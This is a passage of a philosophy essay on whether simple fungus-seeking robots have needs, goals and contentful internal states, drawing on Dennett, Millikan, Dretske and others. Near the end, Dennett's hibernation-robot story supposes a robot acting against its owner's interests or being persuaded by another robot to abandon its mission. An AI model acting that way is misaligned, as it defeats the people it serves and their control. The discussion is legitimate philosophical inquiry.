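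What a creature pursues can also differ from what it needs. Larry Wright's example was freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that they move to keep the light around them constant, but Wright held that they do this because it secures their oxygen. Okasha suggests that the real benefit is probably avoiding predators, but agrees that the benefit need not be the goal. In the same way, a robot might follow the color of fungus and stay supplied with fuel only because that color and fuel are usually found together.

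Okasha doubts that the things we call goal-directed have much in common. A tadpole becomes a frog and a salmon finds its stream by quite different means, and perhaps we group them together only because both remind us of a person trying to do something. If there is a common feature, Okasha thinks the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps bring it about. If so, we can find evidence of a goal by watching the robot from outside, but we can't learn what having a goal consists in that way.

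McShea looks instead at the robot's surroundings. He accepts that the ball is goal-directed, though only minimally, and claims that every known goal-directed system consists of a small thing moving inside a larger physical structure that guides it. He calls this larger structure a *field*. The earth's magnetic field guides a sea turtle back to the beach where it hatched, and the sound of a ship guides a homing torpedo. Because the field surrounds it, the turtle or torpedo can start almost anywhere and recover when something knocks it off course. McShea does not dispute the 1943 account of how the torpedo's electronics work, but points out that the electronics alone contain no information about where the ship is.

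*Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) supports this with an experiment on dung beetles, which carry their dung away from the pile in a straight line so that other beetles can't steal it. Researchers put small shields on some beetles' heads to block their view of the night sky. Those beetles lost their way, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept straight.

For the fungus-seeking robots, the field would be the light or scent spreading from the fungus. This helps explain how they find it, but not why they set out. In the same field, a robot with 31 units in reserve ignores the light or scent and a robot with 29 follows it, so the difference must lie inside the robot. McShea can reply that fields inside an organism also guide its parts, and Babcock and McShea even count wants as fields. In *Machine wanting* (2013), McShea suggested that human wanting probably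 involves a neural field, and that a machine might need a new kind of hardware to want things in the same way. But if an internal field is whatever switches the motors to searching, the collector robot has one too. *Living systems are targeted* (2025), a critique of field theory, describes the theory as modeling every system on artifacts, which would make it a poor tool for separating a robot's own ends from its builder's.

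### A score for goal-directedness

Dennett argued that we are justified in crediting a system with goals when doing so helps us predict what it will do. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It measures how much better we predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

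Suppose that a robot comes to a fork with fungus on one side, equally often the left or the right, and turns toward the fungus 9 times in 10. To score it, we first need a hypothesis about its goal. We can write this as a utility function that gives +1 if the robot gets the fungus and −1 if it doesn't. A robot might pursue this goal well or badly, so MacDermott and colleagues consider a whole range of imaginary robots, from one that turns at random to one that never makes a mistake. Each is as random as it can be for the average utility it achieves. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) For a fork like this, the imaginary robots follow the rule

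probability of turning toward the fungus = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β represents how reliably the robot pursues the goal. If β is 0, the robot might as well toss a coin. The best match for our robot has a β of ln 3, or about 1.1, which makes the probability 0.9.

The next step is to work out how well this imaginary robot predicts the real one. We take the natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to each turn the real robot made, and average the results:

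0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325

Someone who predicted each turn by tossing a coin would average ln 0.5, or about −0.693. The robot's score is the difference between the two averages, ln 2 − 0.325, or about 0.37 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). A robot that went the right way 8 times in 10 would score 0.19, and one that always did would score 0.69.

The collector robot makes the same turns as the other two, so it also scores 0.37, but it would run just as well without any fungus. Pursuing something therefore doesn't show that a robot needs it. A high score doesn't even show pursuit, because a robot that turned away from fungus 9 times in 10 would also score 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues note that they could fix this by giving avoidance a negative score.

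We can use the same arithmetic to test for something closer to hunger. Suppose the "low" signal is on at half the forks and off at the other half. When it is on, the robot turns toward fungus 9 times in 10, and when it is off, the robot turns at random. Overall, it goes toward fungus 7 times in 10. The hypothesis that it simply pursues fungus scores only 0.08 nats per fork, while the hypothesis that it pursues fungus *when its reserve is low* scores 0.18. The higher score is good evidence that the search depends on the reserve. But we would get the same two figures for the collector robot if we replaced the reserve with the number in its memory.

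The score also doesn't help with Toda's distinction between ends and means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision is connected to an outcome only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for being directed at the step as at the outcome, when every possible utility function over each is considered. So if turning left or right affects the battery robot's survival only through whether it eats, the robot will score at least as high for aiming at eating as for aiming at survival.

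A low score can also mislead. MacDermott and colleagues put a simulated agent in a small grid with a cliff and gusts of wind, and made the target area larger and larger. The agent always behaved optimally, but its score for reaching the target fell, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. Likewise, a robot in a meadow full of fungus could eat constantly and still score close to zero. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of evidence, and warn that a lack of evidence for a goal does not mean there isn't one.

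Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a particular model fits a particular system. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate their measure with a mouse looking for cheese, and Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or staving off hunger. They also point out that once a second mouse competes for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

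They are right that a score depends on which goals we thought to test, but that doesn't make every hypothesis equally good. If the mouse stops looking for cheese after we feed it something else, that supports the hypothesis that it was looking because it was hungry.

### Interfering with the robots

Feeding the mouse is an *intervention*, in which we change one thing and see whether the behavior changes. Suppose the three robots recognize fungus by its color, the self-rebuilding robot's reserve is its stock of repair material, and the collector robot adds 20 to its number whenever it picks something up. The robots behave alike when we leave them alone, but not always when we intervene.

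| Intervention | Battery robot | Self-rebuilding robot | Collector robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the fungus as the robot approaches | Changes course | Changes course | Changes course |
| Fit a lens that makes stones look like fungus and fungus look like stones | Goes after stones until it stops | Goes after stones until it falls apart | Takes stones to the museum |
| Connect a charging cable when the "low" signal is on | Stops looking | Keeps looking | Keeps looking |
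| Swap the fungus for a look-alike with no food value | Takes one and keeps looking | Takes one and keeps looking | Takes one and goes back to its other work |

Moving the fungus distinguishes all three robots from a machine that follows a fixed route and happens to pass some fungus. Charging the battery sets the battery robot apart because its search regulates its energy, whereas the self-rebuilding robot still lacks material for its joints. The look-alike sets the collector robot apart because its search regulates a count. If we reset the gauge to 100 but leave the tank empty, all three robots stop looking, because they respond to the reserve only through the gauge.

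A well-known thought experiment uses a similar lens on a robot with a camera and a laser. The robot moves forward, scans its surroundings, fires at anything blue enough and moves on. Anyone watching would say that it was trying to rid the world of blue objects, but that goal predicts its behavior well only in ordinary surroundings. If we put it in a room where a gray projector casts a blue hologram, it fires at the hologram every time and never at the projector. If we fit a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it starts shooting yellow things and makes no attempt to remove the lens.

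Reducing the amount of blue that its camera registers doesn't fit well as the robot's goal either, because the robot could achieve that by covering its camera, and it never does. It also moves on after each shot without checking whether the blue has gone. Each shot is like the snake's strike described by Rosenblueth and colleagues, which is too fast for the snake to correct once it has begun. When the battery robot goes after stones, by contrast, its reserve keeps falling and the "low" signal stays on, so something in it registers the failure. But it can't change what it looks for, so it runs down anyway.

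Okasha describes the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's test for this kind of flexibility in animals. A rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and then the experimenter makes the reward unattractive. If the rat goes on pressing, the behavior is only a habit. Dickinson also requires that the animal be able to learn that the reward now depends on a different action, which Okasha considers too strict. The battery robot fails even the first part of the test. Its search as a whole depends on its reserve, but its way of searching is a habit, since it will approach the hundredth worthless look-alike just as it did the first.

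Tests like these can also show that behavior is less clever than it looks. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way. Experiments found that they follow a simple rule based on horizontal lines in their field of view, although they appear to plan the route in advance.

A 2026 workshop paper, *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, proposes interventions of this kind for systems ranging from simple physical ones to organisms and language models. The aim is to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store information about a goal and keep it stable. If we raised the fungus-seeking robots' stored threshold from 30 to 60, they would set out for food earlier, but so would the collector robot, because it has a threshold too.

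An engineer could also remove the remaining differences between the two robots in the table. The museum might want only nutritious specimens, so the collector robot could test each one and count only those that pass. The engineer could wire the count to a charging socket so that connecting a cable raised the count. The collector robot would then respond to all four interventions exactly as the battery robot does. Interventions are much better than observation at showing what a search depends on, but they can't show that the searcher needs what it finds. We can learn that only by letting the reserve run out and seeing what happens to the robot.

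### Two networks that catch food

Some researchers think that when two systems behave equally well, only one may have goals that mean something to the system itself. Albantakis (2017) argues for this in *A Tale of Two Animats*, using simulated creatures. Blocks fall one at a time, and the creature moves left or right underneath. It has to catch blocks of size 1, which count as food, and avoid blocks of size 3, which count as danger. Its brain is a network of at most eight on-off elements: two sensors, two motors and up to four in between. Albantakis's group evolved 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations through selection and random mutation. Thirteen of them produced creatures that never made a mistake.

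About half of these successful strains had loops in their networks, so that some elements affected each other. In the rest, signals passed only forward, from sensors toward motors. Albantakis compares one network of each kind. Both catch every food block and avoid every dangerous one, but Albantakis holds that only the looped network contains a causally autonomous whole, while the other is a chain of switches that an observer chooses to treat as one thing.

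This verdict depends on *integrated information theory*, which is better known as a theory of consciousness. The theory assigns a system a quantity called Φ (phi), roughly the information that would be lost by dividing the system where division does the least damage. A network whose signals only pass forward has a Φ of zero, because some part of it is always unaffected by the rest. Nothing in the two creatures' performance favors either, so someone who rejects the theory has no reason to treat them differently. In a harder version of the task, evolution produced more integrated networks, which suggests that integration can be useful. But Albantakis accepts that, in principle, a large enough forward-only network could do any task.

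Even if the theory is right, the autonomous whole in the looped network consists of just two elements and includes neither the sensors nor the motors. Albantakis thinks such a pair could at best draw distinctions like "same" and "different", which is much less than having the goal of catching food. The blocks are also called food, but a creature that misses one doesn't weaken. It gets a lower score and leaves fewer descendants, which puts it in much the same position as the collector robot.

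## Are its internal states about its need?

Without its gauge, the battery robot could wander about eating any fungus it bumped into. It would need fungus as much as before, but nothing inside it would be about that need. The gauge gives the robot a state that might be about its need, the "low" signal that sends it looking for food.

This signal could mean "the voltage is down", "energy is short" or, judging by where the robot goes next, "there is fungus to find". It could also be an order rather than a report, in which case the best translation is "eat". The choice affects what would count as a mistake, because an order can't be false, although the robot might fail to carry it out.

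A stuck gauge is a useful case for comparing theories of content. Suppose the gauge sticks at 80 units while the robot is working. After 51 steps the reserve is down to 29, and the "low" signal should come on but doesn't. After 70 steps the reserve is down to 10, the gauge still reads 80, and the robot is ten steps from stopping. Most people would say something in the robot is now mistaken. We should be able to use a theory of content to decide whether they are right and, if so, what the mistake is about.

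### Whatever ends the restlessness

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Russell thought that animals often act without having a goal in mind, even when they seem to have one. A hungry animal keeps moving about until it eats, but it may not be thinking of food. A bird building its first nest can't foresee the eggs and chicks to come, and does each thing because it has an impulse to do it. Russell thought that desire works in the same way, as a push from behind that begins with discomfort. By discomfort he meant whatever it is about a sensation that sets off movements tending to end that sensation. On his account, the desire is *for* whatever state of affairs brings the movements to rest.

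Russell counted only movements that depend on nervous tissue, which would exclude robots. If we drop that restriction, his theory fits the battery robot quite well. The "low" signal sets the robot moving and a meal switches the signal off, so on his theory the signal is a desire for a meal.

Russell's theory allows people to be wrong about what they want, since only experience can show what will make a discomfort stop. He describes a jilted lover who wants revenge but decides to travel round the world, and finds the East disappointing. The lover's mistake is a false belief about his desire. When the robot's gauge sticks at 80, however, the robot isn't restless, so by Russell's definition it has no desire for food, and nothing that could be mistaken.

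Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a worse problem for Russell's theory. If he wanted an apple and a punch in the stomach took away his appetite, the theory implies that he had wanted the punch. Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, writes that Wittgenstein was apparently the first to make this objection and that Anthony Kenny later developed it. Griffin adds that Russell had once used much the same argument against William James. The robot's equivalent of the punch is a hammer blow that breaks the wire carrying the "low" signal.

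According to Baumann's *Ludwig’s Punch and Bertie’s Comeback*, Wittgenstein thought Russell had missed that a desire is connected to its object by its nature. A wish for an apple specifies an apple, whatever happens afterward. That seems right about wishes we can put into words, but it doesn't explain how a voltage in a wire could specify anything.

There are also desires that nothing ends. Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* (2023), imagines someone with an eating disorder who will never stop being hungry, however much they eat. Russell's definition makes it hard to see what this hunger could be for, yet it is plainly hunger for food.

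In the early 1990s, J. T. Whyte tried to repair the theory by proposing that a desire is for what *normally* satisfies it, and that satisfying a desire also reinforces the behavior that led to the satisfaction. Someone who finds an apple in the kitchen is more likely to look there next time, but a punch in the stomach doesn't teach anyone to look for punches. The three robots don't learn, so only the "normally" condition can apply to them. "Normally" can't just mean "usually", because if technicians silenced nine signals in ten with a hammer, the signal would still seem to be for getting fungus. Many philosophers have instead tried to explain what is normal by what the signal's mechanism is for.

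### Carrying information

Another approach is to look at what turns the signal on. Fred Dretske held that a state *indicates* a fact if, given certain background conditions, the state never occurs without that fact. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells. If squirrels began ringing doorbells because people had started making them out of nuts, the sound would no longer indicate that a person was there.

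Indication alone can't explain how a state can be wrong. Once the gauge has stuck at 80, its reading no longer indicates anything about the reserve, so it can't indicate the wrong level. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, which is roughly what some process recruited it to indicate. If the gauge's function is to indicate the level of the reserve, then even when it is stuck, a reading of 80 represents the reserve as 80, and the reading is wrong by 70 units.

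Dretske saw a difficulty with this, which he illustrated with ocean bacteria that avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and so guide them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. This looks like a mistake about where the oxygen is, but if the magnets' function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked correctly.

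The same problem arises for the robot if its gauge works by measuring the battery's voltage. In freezing weather, the voltage can drop while the battery still holds plenty of energy. A "low" signal would then be false if it means that energy is short, but true if it means that the voltage is down. The stuck gauge doesn't reveal this problem because the voltage and the energy are both low in that case.

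At first Dretske thought learning would solve this. A robot might learn to detect a shortage from its dim lights and slow wheels as well as from its voltage, and keep finding new signs. No fixed list of signs would then match what its signal was tracking, so the shortage itself would be the best candidate. But Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, so the list is finite. Requiring learning would also deny definite content to an animal's unlearned states. Dretske later dropped learning as a condition for having content, but kept it as a condition for content that explains behavior.

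### What selection favored

Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander all base content on selected-effect functions. They want to explain original content, so the selection has to happen without anyone intending it, through evolution or something like trial-and-error learning. To apply their theories, suppose that the robots' circuits evolved by blind variation and selection, as those of Albantakis's simulated creatures did. (Whether an engineer's choices could do the same job is part of the dispute over whose aims a machine has.)

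Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains what a signal means by the behavior it leads to. When vervet monkeys hear one kind of alarm call, they look up. This helps them only if there is an eagle, so the call means "eagle", even if clouds and airplanes set off most of the calls. In general, when something uses a signal to guide its behavior toward an end, the signal's content is the condition in which that behavior would achieve the end.

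When the "low" signal comes on, the robot goes to the nearest fungus and eats it. If the goal is to get fuel into the reserve, this works as long as there is fungus within reach and the reserve has room. The signal would then mean something close to "there is fungus to find", and would be false in a field without fungus, however low the reserve was. But a robot that ate all the time would get no other work done. If the goal is to avoid running out while wasting as little time as possible, the signal means something more like "it is time to eat".

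Papineau chooses between such descriptions by asking for a part's *specific* function, the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce. Pumping is the heart's specific function, because a heart can still pump when the lungs have failed. Similarly, a desire for water has done its job once the water is in the body, even if the stomach is malfunctioning. By this reasoning, if we treat the "low" signal as a desire, it is a desire for fungus in the hopper, and survival is too remote to be part of its content. A state could therefore be about food, and exist because the robot needs food, without being about the need.

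Frogs snap at anything small, dark and moving. Millikan holds that the state behind the snap means "frog food", because snapping helped frogs only when it caught food. Neander argues that the meaning depends on what the frog's visual system was selected to respond to. That system can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favored it for responding to it, and she concludes that the state means "something small, dark and moving".

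The robot's gauge can't detect fungus, so on Neander's theory the "low" signal isn't about fungus. The gauge responds to the energy level by responding to the voltage. Neander holds that when a mechanism responds to one thing by responding to another, its signal is about the first. The "low" signal therefore means "energy is short", which is false on the freezing morning.

Paul Pietroski's imaginary kimu show how far these approaches can diverge. The kimu are color-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red and enjoy it. Each morning these kimu climb a hill, perhaps to see the sunrise, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that the kimu's inner state means "fewer snorf this way", although a kimu might not recognize a snorf if it met one. On Neander's theory, the state means "red". Pietroski points out that these kimu would eagerly approach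 the snorf if we planted a red flag among them.

Papineau answers that a state whose only effect is to keep the kimu away from snorf can naturally mean safety. It would mean red if the kimu also used it to find apples or avoid blood. The "low" signal has only one use, so by this argument we should interpret it by its benefit. That seems reasonable for such a simple circuit, but it makes it rather easy for a state to be about a need, since any single-purpose switch that selection favored for keeping a creature fed would qualify.

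All these theories count the stuck gauge's reading as wrong, and none requires the gauge ever to have been perfectly reliable, though Dretske's strict definition of indication seems to. On Neander's theory, the reading is wrong about how much energy is in reserve, while on Millikan's and Papineau's, it is wrong about whatever has to be true for the robot to do well by carrying on with its work.

### Keeping the system going

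In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea argues that a system can acquire the function of producing an effect not only through natural selection but also through learning, or because producing the effect has helped that individual system persist. On his account, a state has content if its correlation with something in the world helps explain how the system produces the effect.

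On this account, a robot's internal states can be about something even if the robot has no ancestors. If the self-rebuilding robot has survived its first hundred meals partly because its "low" signal came on when the reserve was low, then the signal is about the reserve, and if the gauge sticks, its reading is mistaken. The battery robot qualifies only if stopping counts as failing to persist, the same difficulty it raised for Holm's account of interests. The collector robot's count has never helped keep the robot going, so the count's content would have to come from selection, learning or design.

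Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), give an account that doesn't rely on history. They start from organizational functions and extend the idea from the parts of a body to behavior. When someone opens a fridge, reaching depends on the legs holding firm, and grasping depends on reaching. On their account, an error occurs when such patterns fail to fit together, which they call *incoordination*.

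Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake that infants make at 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of several seconds, the infant reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a conflict between the habit of reaching toward A, strengthened by repetition, and a short-term memory of the toy at B. Their explanation doesn't require the infant to have a false belief about where the toy is.

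The self-rebuilding robot's joints will last only if it starts looking for fungus in time, and it doesn't when its gauge is stuck. So the theory can count this as a failure by the robot's own standards, even if no owner cares about the robot. But it doesn't explain what the gauge is wrong *about*. Barandiaran and Rama focus on purpose and hope their account will be useful to different theories of meaning.

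They also set a high standard for goal-directed behavior. After a failure, an agent should adjust what it did, try another method, or turn to another goal that makes sense given the failure. Blindly repeating the same action doesn't count. The battery robot never learns to avoid worthless look-alikes, so it appears not to meet this standard.

### Is hunger a report at all?

Dennis Stampe thought that hunger and thirst represent bodily needs. Colin Klein thinks they are commands from the body, so hunger is a command to eat. Matthen rejects both ideas and argues that hunger is simply a desire to eat, which we don't derive from any other desire, such as the desire to be healthy.

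Matthen argues that hunger isn't a report, because no single fact corresponds to it. People get hungry at their usual mealtimes, when they smell good food, when they expect to enjoy the company, and when they believe, even wrongly, that their last meal was small. They also have to feel full long before their stored energy recovers, because digestion is slow and they would otherwise eat for hours. The body follows a strategy for keeping its energy at a healthy level, and hunger comes when that strategy requires eating.

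Matthen argues, against Klein, that a command gives us a reason to act only if we accept the authority behind it. Klein thinks we do accept the body's authority. But a hungry dog eats what is in its bowl without accepting any authority, and Matthen thinks human hunger works just as directly. Other reasons can still outweigh it, as when someone due at a PhD examination wants to eat but decides to wait. Matthen thinks animals that move around have hunger because, unlike barnacles, they have to choose between looking for food, sleeping and hiding.

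The robots' "low" signal differs from hunger in both respects. It comes on for only one reason, so Matthen's argument against reports doesn't apply to it, and "energy is short" remains a reasonable translation. It also makes the robot drop everything else rather than weigh food against other work, so it is more like a reflex than a desire. To build something closer to hunger, an engineer would have to make the signal respond to other things too, such as nightfall or an unusually rich patch of fungus, and let other tasks compete with it.

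A simple signal could also be both a report and an order. Millikan calls such states "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after Doctor Dolittle's two-headed animal. On that view, the signal means both "energy is short" and "eat."

If the signal is only an order or a desire, the robot with the stuck gauge isn't mistaken about anything. Klein could say that the order to eat never came, but an order that never came isn't false. For Matthen, to feel hungry is to be hungry, so a robot whose signal stays off is not hungry, even with 10 units left. We can still say that its appetite is working badly, just as Matthen explains eating disorders partly by hunger that comes at the wrong times.

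In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) argue for a more demanding condition, that things matter to a program only if it sees itself as having goals. They have built software that works out what its goals might be by observing its own actions. None of the three robots sees itself as having goals, so by this standard fungus would not matter to any of them. This may be a reasonable condition for having concerns, but it is too strict for content in general, because a frog can presumably see a fly without any view of its own goals.

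### Tampering with the gauge

If someone resets the gauge to 100 when the reserve is at 25, the robot goes back to work without eating. Has it got what the signal was meant to help it get?

Drugs such as Ozempic do something similar to people by imitating the hormones that produce a feeling of fullness. Matthen treats this fullness as genuine, so the person is no longer hungry. But if hunger is a desire to eat, the drug, like the punch in the stomach, has removed the desire without satisfying it, since the person hasn't eaten. Russell's theory fails because it can't distinguish satisfying a desire from removing it.

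| Theory | Gauge stuck at 80, reserve at 10 | Gauge reset to 100, no fuel added |
|---|---|---|
| Russell: whatever ends the search | No mistake | Desire satisfied |
| Whyte: what normally satisfies and reinforces | No mistake | Desire gone, not satisfied |
| Dretske: what the gauge should indicate | Mistaken about energy or voltage | Mistaken about energy or voltage |
| Millikan and Papineau: what success depends on | Mistaken about whether to keep working | Desire gone, not satisfied |
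| Neander: what the gauge should respond to | Mistaken about energy | Mistaken about energy |
| Shea: what has helped the robot persist | Mistaken about the reserve | Mistaken about the reserve |
| Barandiaran and Rama: present self-maintenance | A failure, with no definite content | A failure, with no definite content |
| Klein: a command to eat | No command | Command gone, not obeyed |
| Matthen: a desire to eat | Not hungry, so no mistake | Desire gone, not satisfied |

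Separating the gauge from the signal resolves some of this disagreement. The gauge's reading is a good candidate for a report about the reserve, and it can be false. The "low" signal is a good candidate for a drive to eat, which the robot can satisfy or fail to satisfy. A robot with only the drive could never be wrong about its reserve, and one with only the gauge would have no reason to act on the reading. To find a state that is about a machine's need, we should therefore look at how its gauges and drives work together.

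### A robot with no past

Dretske imagined a freak storm in a junkyard that produces an almost exact copy of his old car. Suppose the storm instead produces a copy of the self-rebuilding robot, with 25 units in reserve and the "low" signal on. Its joints start to decay at once. Holm's and Bruckner's theories imply that it needs fungus in its own right from the first moment, because on those theories need depends only on how a system maintains itself. But nothing selected the signal, and the robot hasn't learned anything. If content depends on history, the signal isn't about the reserve, fungus or anything else.

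The best-known case of this kind is Donald Davidson's Swampman (1987), an exact physical copy of Davidson that comes into being by accident. Swampman's conversation would fool Davidson's friends, but on a historical theory he has no beliefs or desires. Many people find this impossible to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that consciousness makes the problem worse. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and that already looks like a state about something. A robot that feels nothing doesn't raise this difficulty, so the historical theory is easier to accept in its case.

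Dretske's example of the copied car supports the historical answer. The copy's gas gauge doesn't move with the amount of gas in the tank, but Dretske argues that we have no basis for calling it broken, since the gauge was never for anything. In the same way, if the accidental robot's gauge had been stuck at 80 from the start, its reading would not be an error.

Papineau gives two replies to Swampman. One is to accept that Swampman represents nothing and change our everyday concept of representation, as people changed their concept of fish when they stopped counting whales as fish. The other is that the theory describes what representation is in the actual world, as chemistry describes what water is, so imaginary cases don't count against it. Papineau admits that if a Swampman really existed, the theory would be false. He thinks this won't happen, because it is incredible that such a complex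 and useful mechanism could arise by chance.

That is convincing for a human brain, but less so for a circuit with one sensor, one threshold and one motor. A loose wire could conceivably make a robot turn toward its charger whenever its voltage fell. Papineau could reply that something so simple doesn't represent anything, but in that case the evolved version of the same circuit may not represent anything either.

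An organizational theory gives the accidental robot's signal a function immediately, because the robot's survival depends on the signal now. Barandiaran and Rama don't discuss Swampman, but their reasons for avoiding history suggest this answer. The theory is most convincing when the gauge works. If the gauge has been stuck from the start, it has never contributed to anything, and it is hard to say why the gauge, rather than some other part, is supposed to start the search. A history of selection would provide the reason.

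On Shea's account, the robot's signal gets its content a little later. Suppose the robot reaches a fungus after ten steps with 15 units left, and the meal brings it to 35. Six steps later the signal comes on again, and by then the earlier signal is part of why the robot still exists. One meal may be too little to establish a function, but it starts the process.

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, AI safety researcher Abram Demski calls something *historically optimized* if some process actually shaped it for a purpose, and *structurally optimized* if we can predict a lot about it by assuming that it serves that purpose. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimized to match the world, so on the structural view they have meaning immediately. But on this view, "1+1=2" would also have meaning if drifting gas happened to form it. One commenter replies that the gas has no mechanism that produces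 or uses the message, whereas Swampman has mechanisms that do both. The accidental robot also has mechanisms that produce and use its messages.

Demski sees the choice between the two views as largely open, but suggests a way to keep the view that content depends on history. Swampman's thoughts might mean nothing at first, but his brain would soon start improving their match with the world as he looked around. This wouldn't help the accidental robot, because its threshold is fixed at 30 and it never corrects its gauge. A robot that checked its gauge against how long each meal lasted, and adjusted the gauge when they didn't match, could acquire content this way.

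The accidental robot needs fungus whichever of these answers is right, because without fungus it will fall apart, even if its signal means nothing. Content can also occur without need. If the collector robot's count has content, it could be wrong about how many specimens the museum has without making the robot any worse off.

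## Are the aims its own or its designer's?

An engineer decided when the battery robot should start looking for fungus. Even if the robot needs fungus, searches for it well, and has a signal that is about its energy, the aim of the search could still be the engineer's and not the robot's, much as the purpose of a letter belongs to the person who wrote it.

### The case for borrowed aims

Searle claims that the French sentence means something only because French speakers use it, and this claim is easy to extend to machines. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) describes learning in 1985 how many philosophers agreed with Searle. Dennett wanted to discuss how a state can be mistaken, and suggested starting with a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal slug as a coin. Jerry Fodor immediately replied that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was right that such artifacts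 have "only derived intentionality".

Dennett rejects the view that a machine's aims are always borrowed from us, and says that the case for it is a persuasive theme and not really an argument. The case begins with a printed encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things only because people wrote it for other people to read. If the text were put into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might think there was somebody in there, but the machine would still be a reference book. A chess program seems to have more of a will of its own, since it tries to win and to hide its plans, but its aims still seem borrowed because we built it to do those things for our amusement.

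Saul Kripke comes closer to giving an argument. He held that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended, not just on the physical object. On his view, a robot that walks past every fungus it meets is broken only if somebody meant it to stop. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor drew a similar line between machines and living things. In the passage Moosavi quotes, he calls a machine's goals derivative and a living thing's goals original, and he thought only original goals could give something a good of its own.

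### A coin tester in Panama

Dennett uses the example of a vending machine with a coin-testing device, which he calls a "two-bitser" because it detects US quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a certain physical state, and the machine accepts the coin. A slug of the right size and weight puts the device into the same state, and we call that a mistake. But the physical explanation is the same in both cases. We call the device a quarter detector, rather than a quarter-or-slug detector, only because its designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters.

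Panama has a coin called the quarter-balboa. American mints struck the ones dated 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so an ordinary vending machine can't distinguish the two. Suppose the coin tester is moved to a soft-drink machine in Panama. It still goes into the same state in response to the same coins. But it is now supposed to accept quarter-balboas, so accepting a US quarter has become a mistake, even though nothing inside the device has changed.

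Dennett, following Ruth Millikan, says that when the device's function changed depends on whether anyone picked it for its new job. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, the first time it accepts one counts as correct. If it reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance there means nothing, though that may change as soon as somebody notices how useful it is.

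Fodor and Searle could agree with all of this, because they think a coin tester doesn't really mean anything. They disagree with Dennett when he says the same about people. He imagines a man called Jones who is used to seeing horses and is taken to a planet of nearly identical animals called schmorses. When Jones sees one, does he wrongly believe that it is a horse, or rightly believe that it is a schmorse? If you feel that there must be a fact about which belief he has, you believe in original intentionality. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact, and that looking further into Jones's head wouldn't reveal one.

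In a letter to Dennett, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1986) objected that examples like the coin tester are misleading. He wrote that few artifacts behave in a way that fits two interpretations, and that those that do fit both because of some symmetry in the problem. He called this the argument from cryptography, presumably because a long coded message rarely has two sensible readings. The argument is a good reason to expect that we can usually work out what a complicated machine is doing. But even if a machine has only one sensible interpretation, that interpretation could still depend on its users, so we can't tell from McCarthy's argument whose aims they are.

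### The robot that carries its owner to 2401

Dennett's second story is about a much more capable machine. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to lie unconscious in a hibernation capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for over 400 years, and you can't count on your distant descendants to care. You could put it in a fixed installation at a site with plenty of water and sunlight, but someone might build a freeway there. Or you could put it inside a giant robot that moves away from danger and looks for new sources of energy. Dennett compares the installation to a plant and the robot to an animal.

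You will be asleep and unable to steer, so the robot must recognize energy sources, anticipate dangers and make new plans as circumstances change. If other people have had the same idea, it will have to compete with their robots for fuel and water, or form alliances with them. It will work out secondary goals for itself, some of which may keep it busy for a century. Some of its plans may be bad for you despite all your precautions. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission for another cause.

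A robot like this would have to keep track of its own internal states and be able to report on them. Dennett thinks it would probably do very well in a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Yet if Fodor and Searle are right about artifacts, it has no more original intentionality than the coin tester. Dennett's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. No artifact has anything more than derived intentionality, however sophisticated it is.
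2. The robot is an artifact that exists to preserve its owner. So its intentionality is derived, even when it acts against its owner's interests.
3. We are the product of a design process too. In Richard Dawkins's picture, natural selection built us as "survival machines" for our genes.
4. We can ignore our genes' interests and choose other goals, but so can the robot ignore its owner's.
5. So our intentionality is derived in the same way as the robot's.

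Dennett thinks people's aims are real even though our intentionality is derived. In his view, a shopping list in your head is no more intrinsically about groceries than one on paper. If anything has original intentionality, he says, it is natural selection. If he is right, we can't dismiss a robot's aims just because they are derived, since ours are too.

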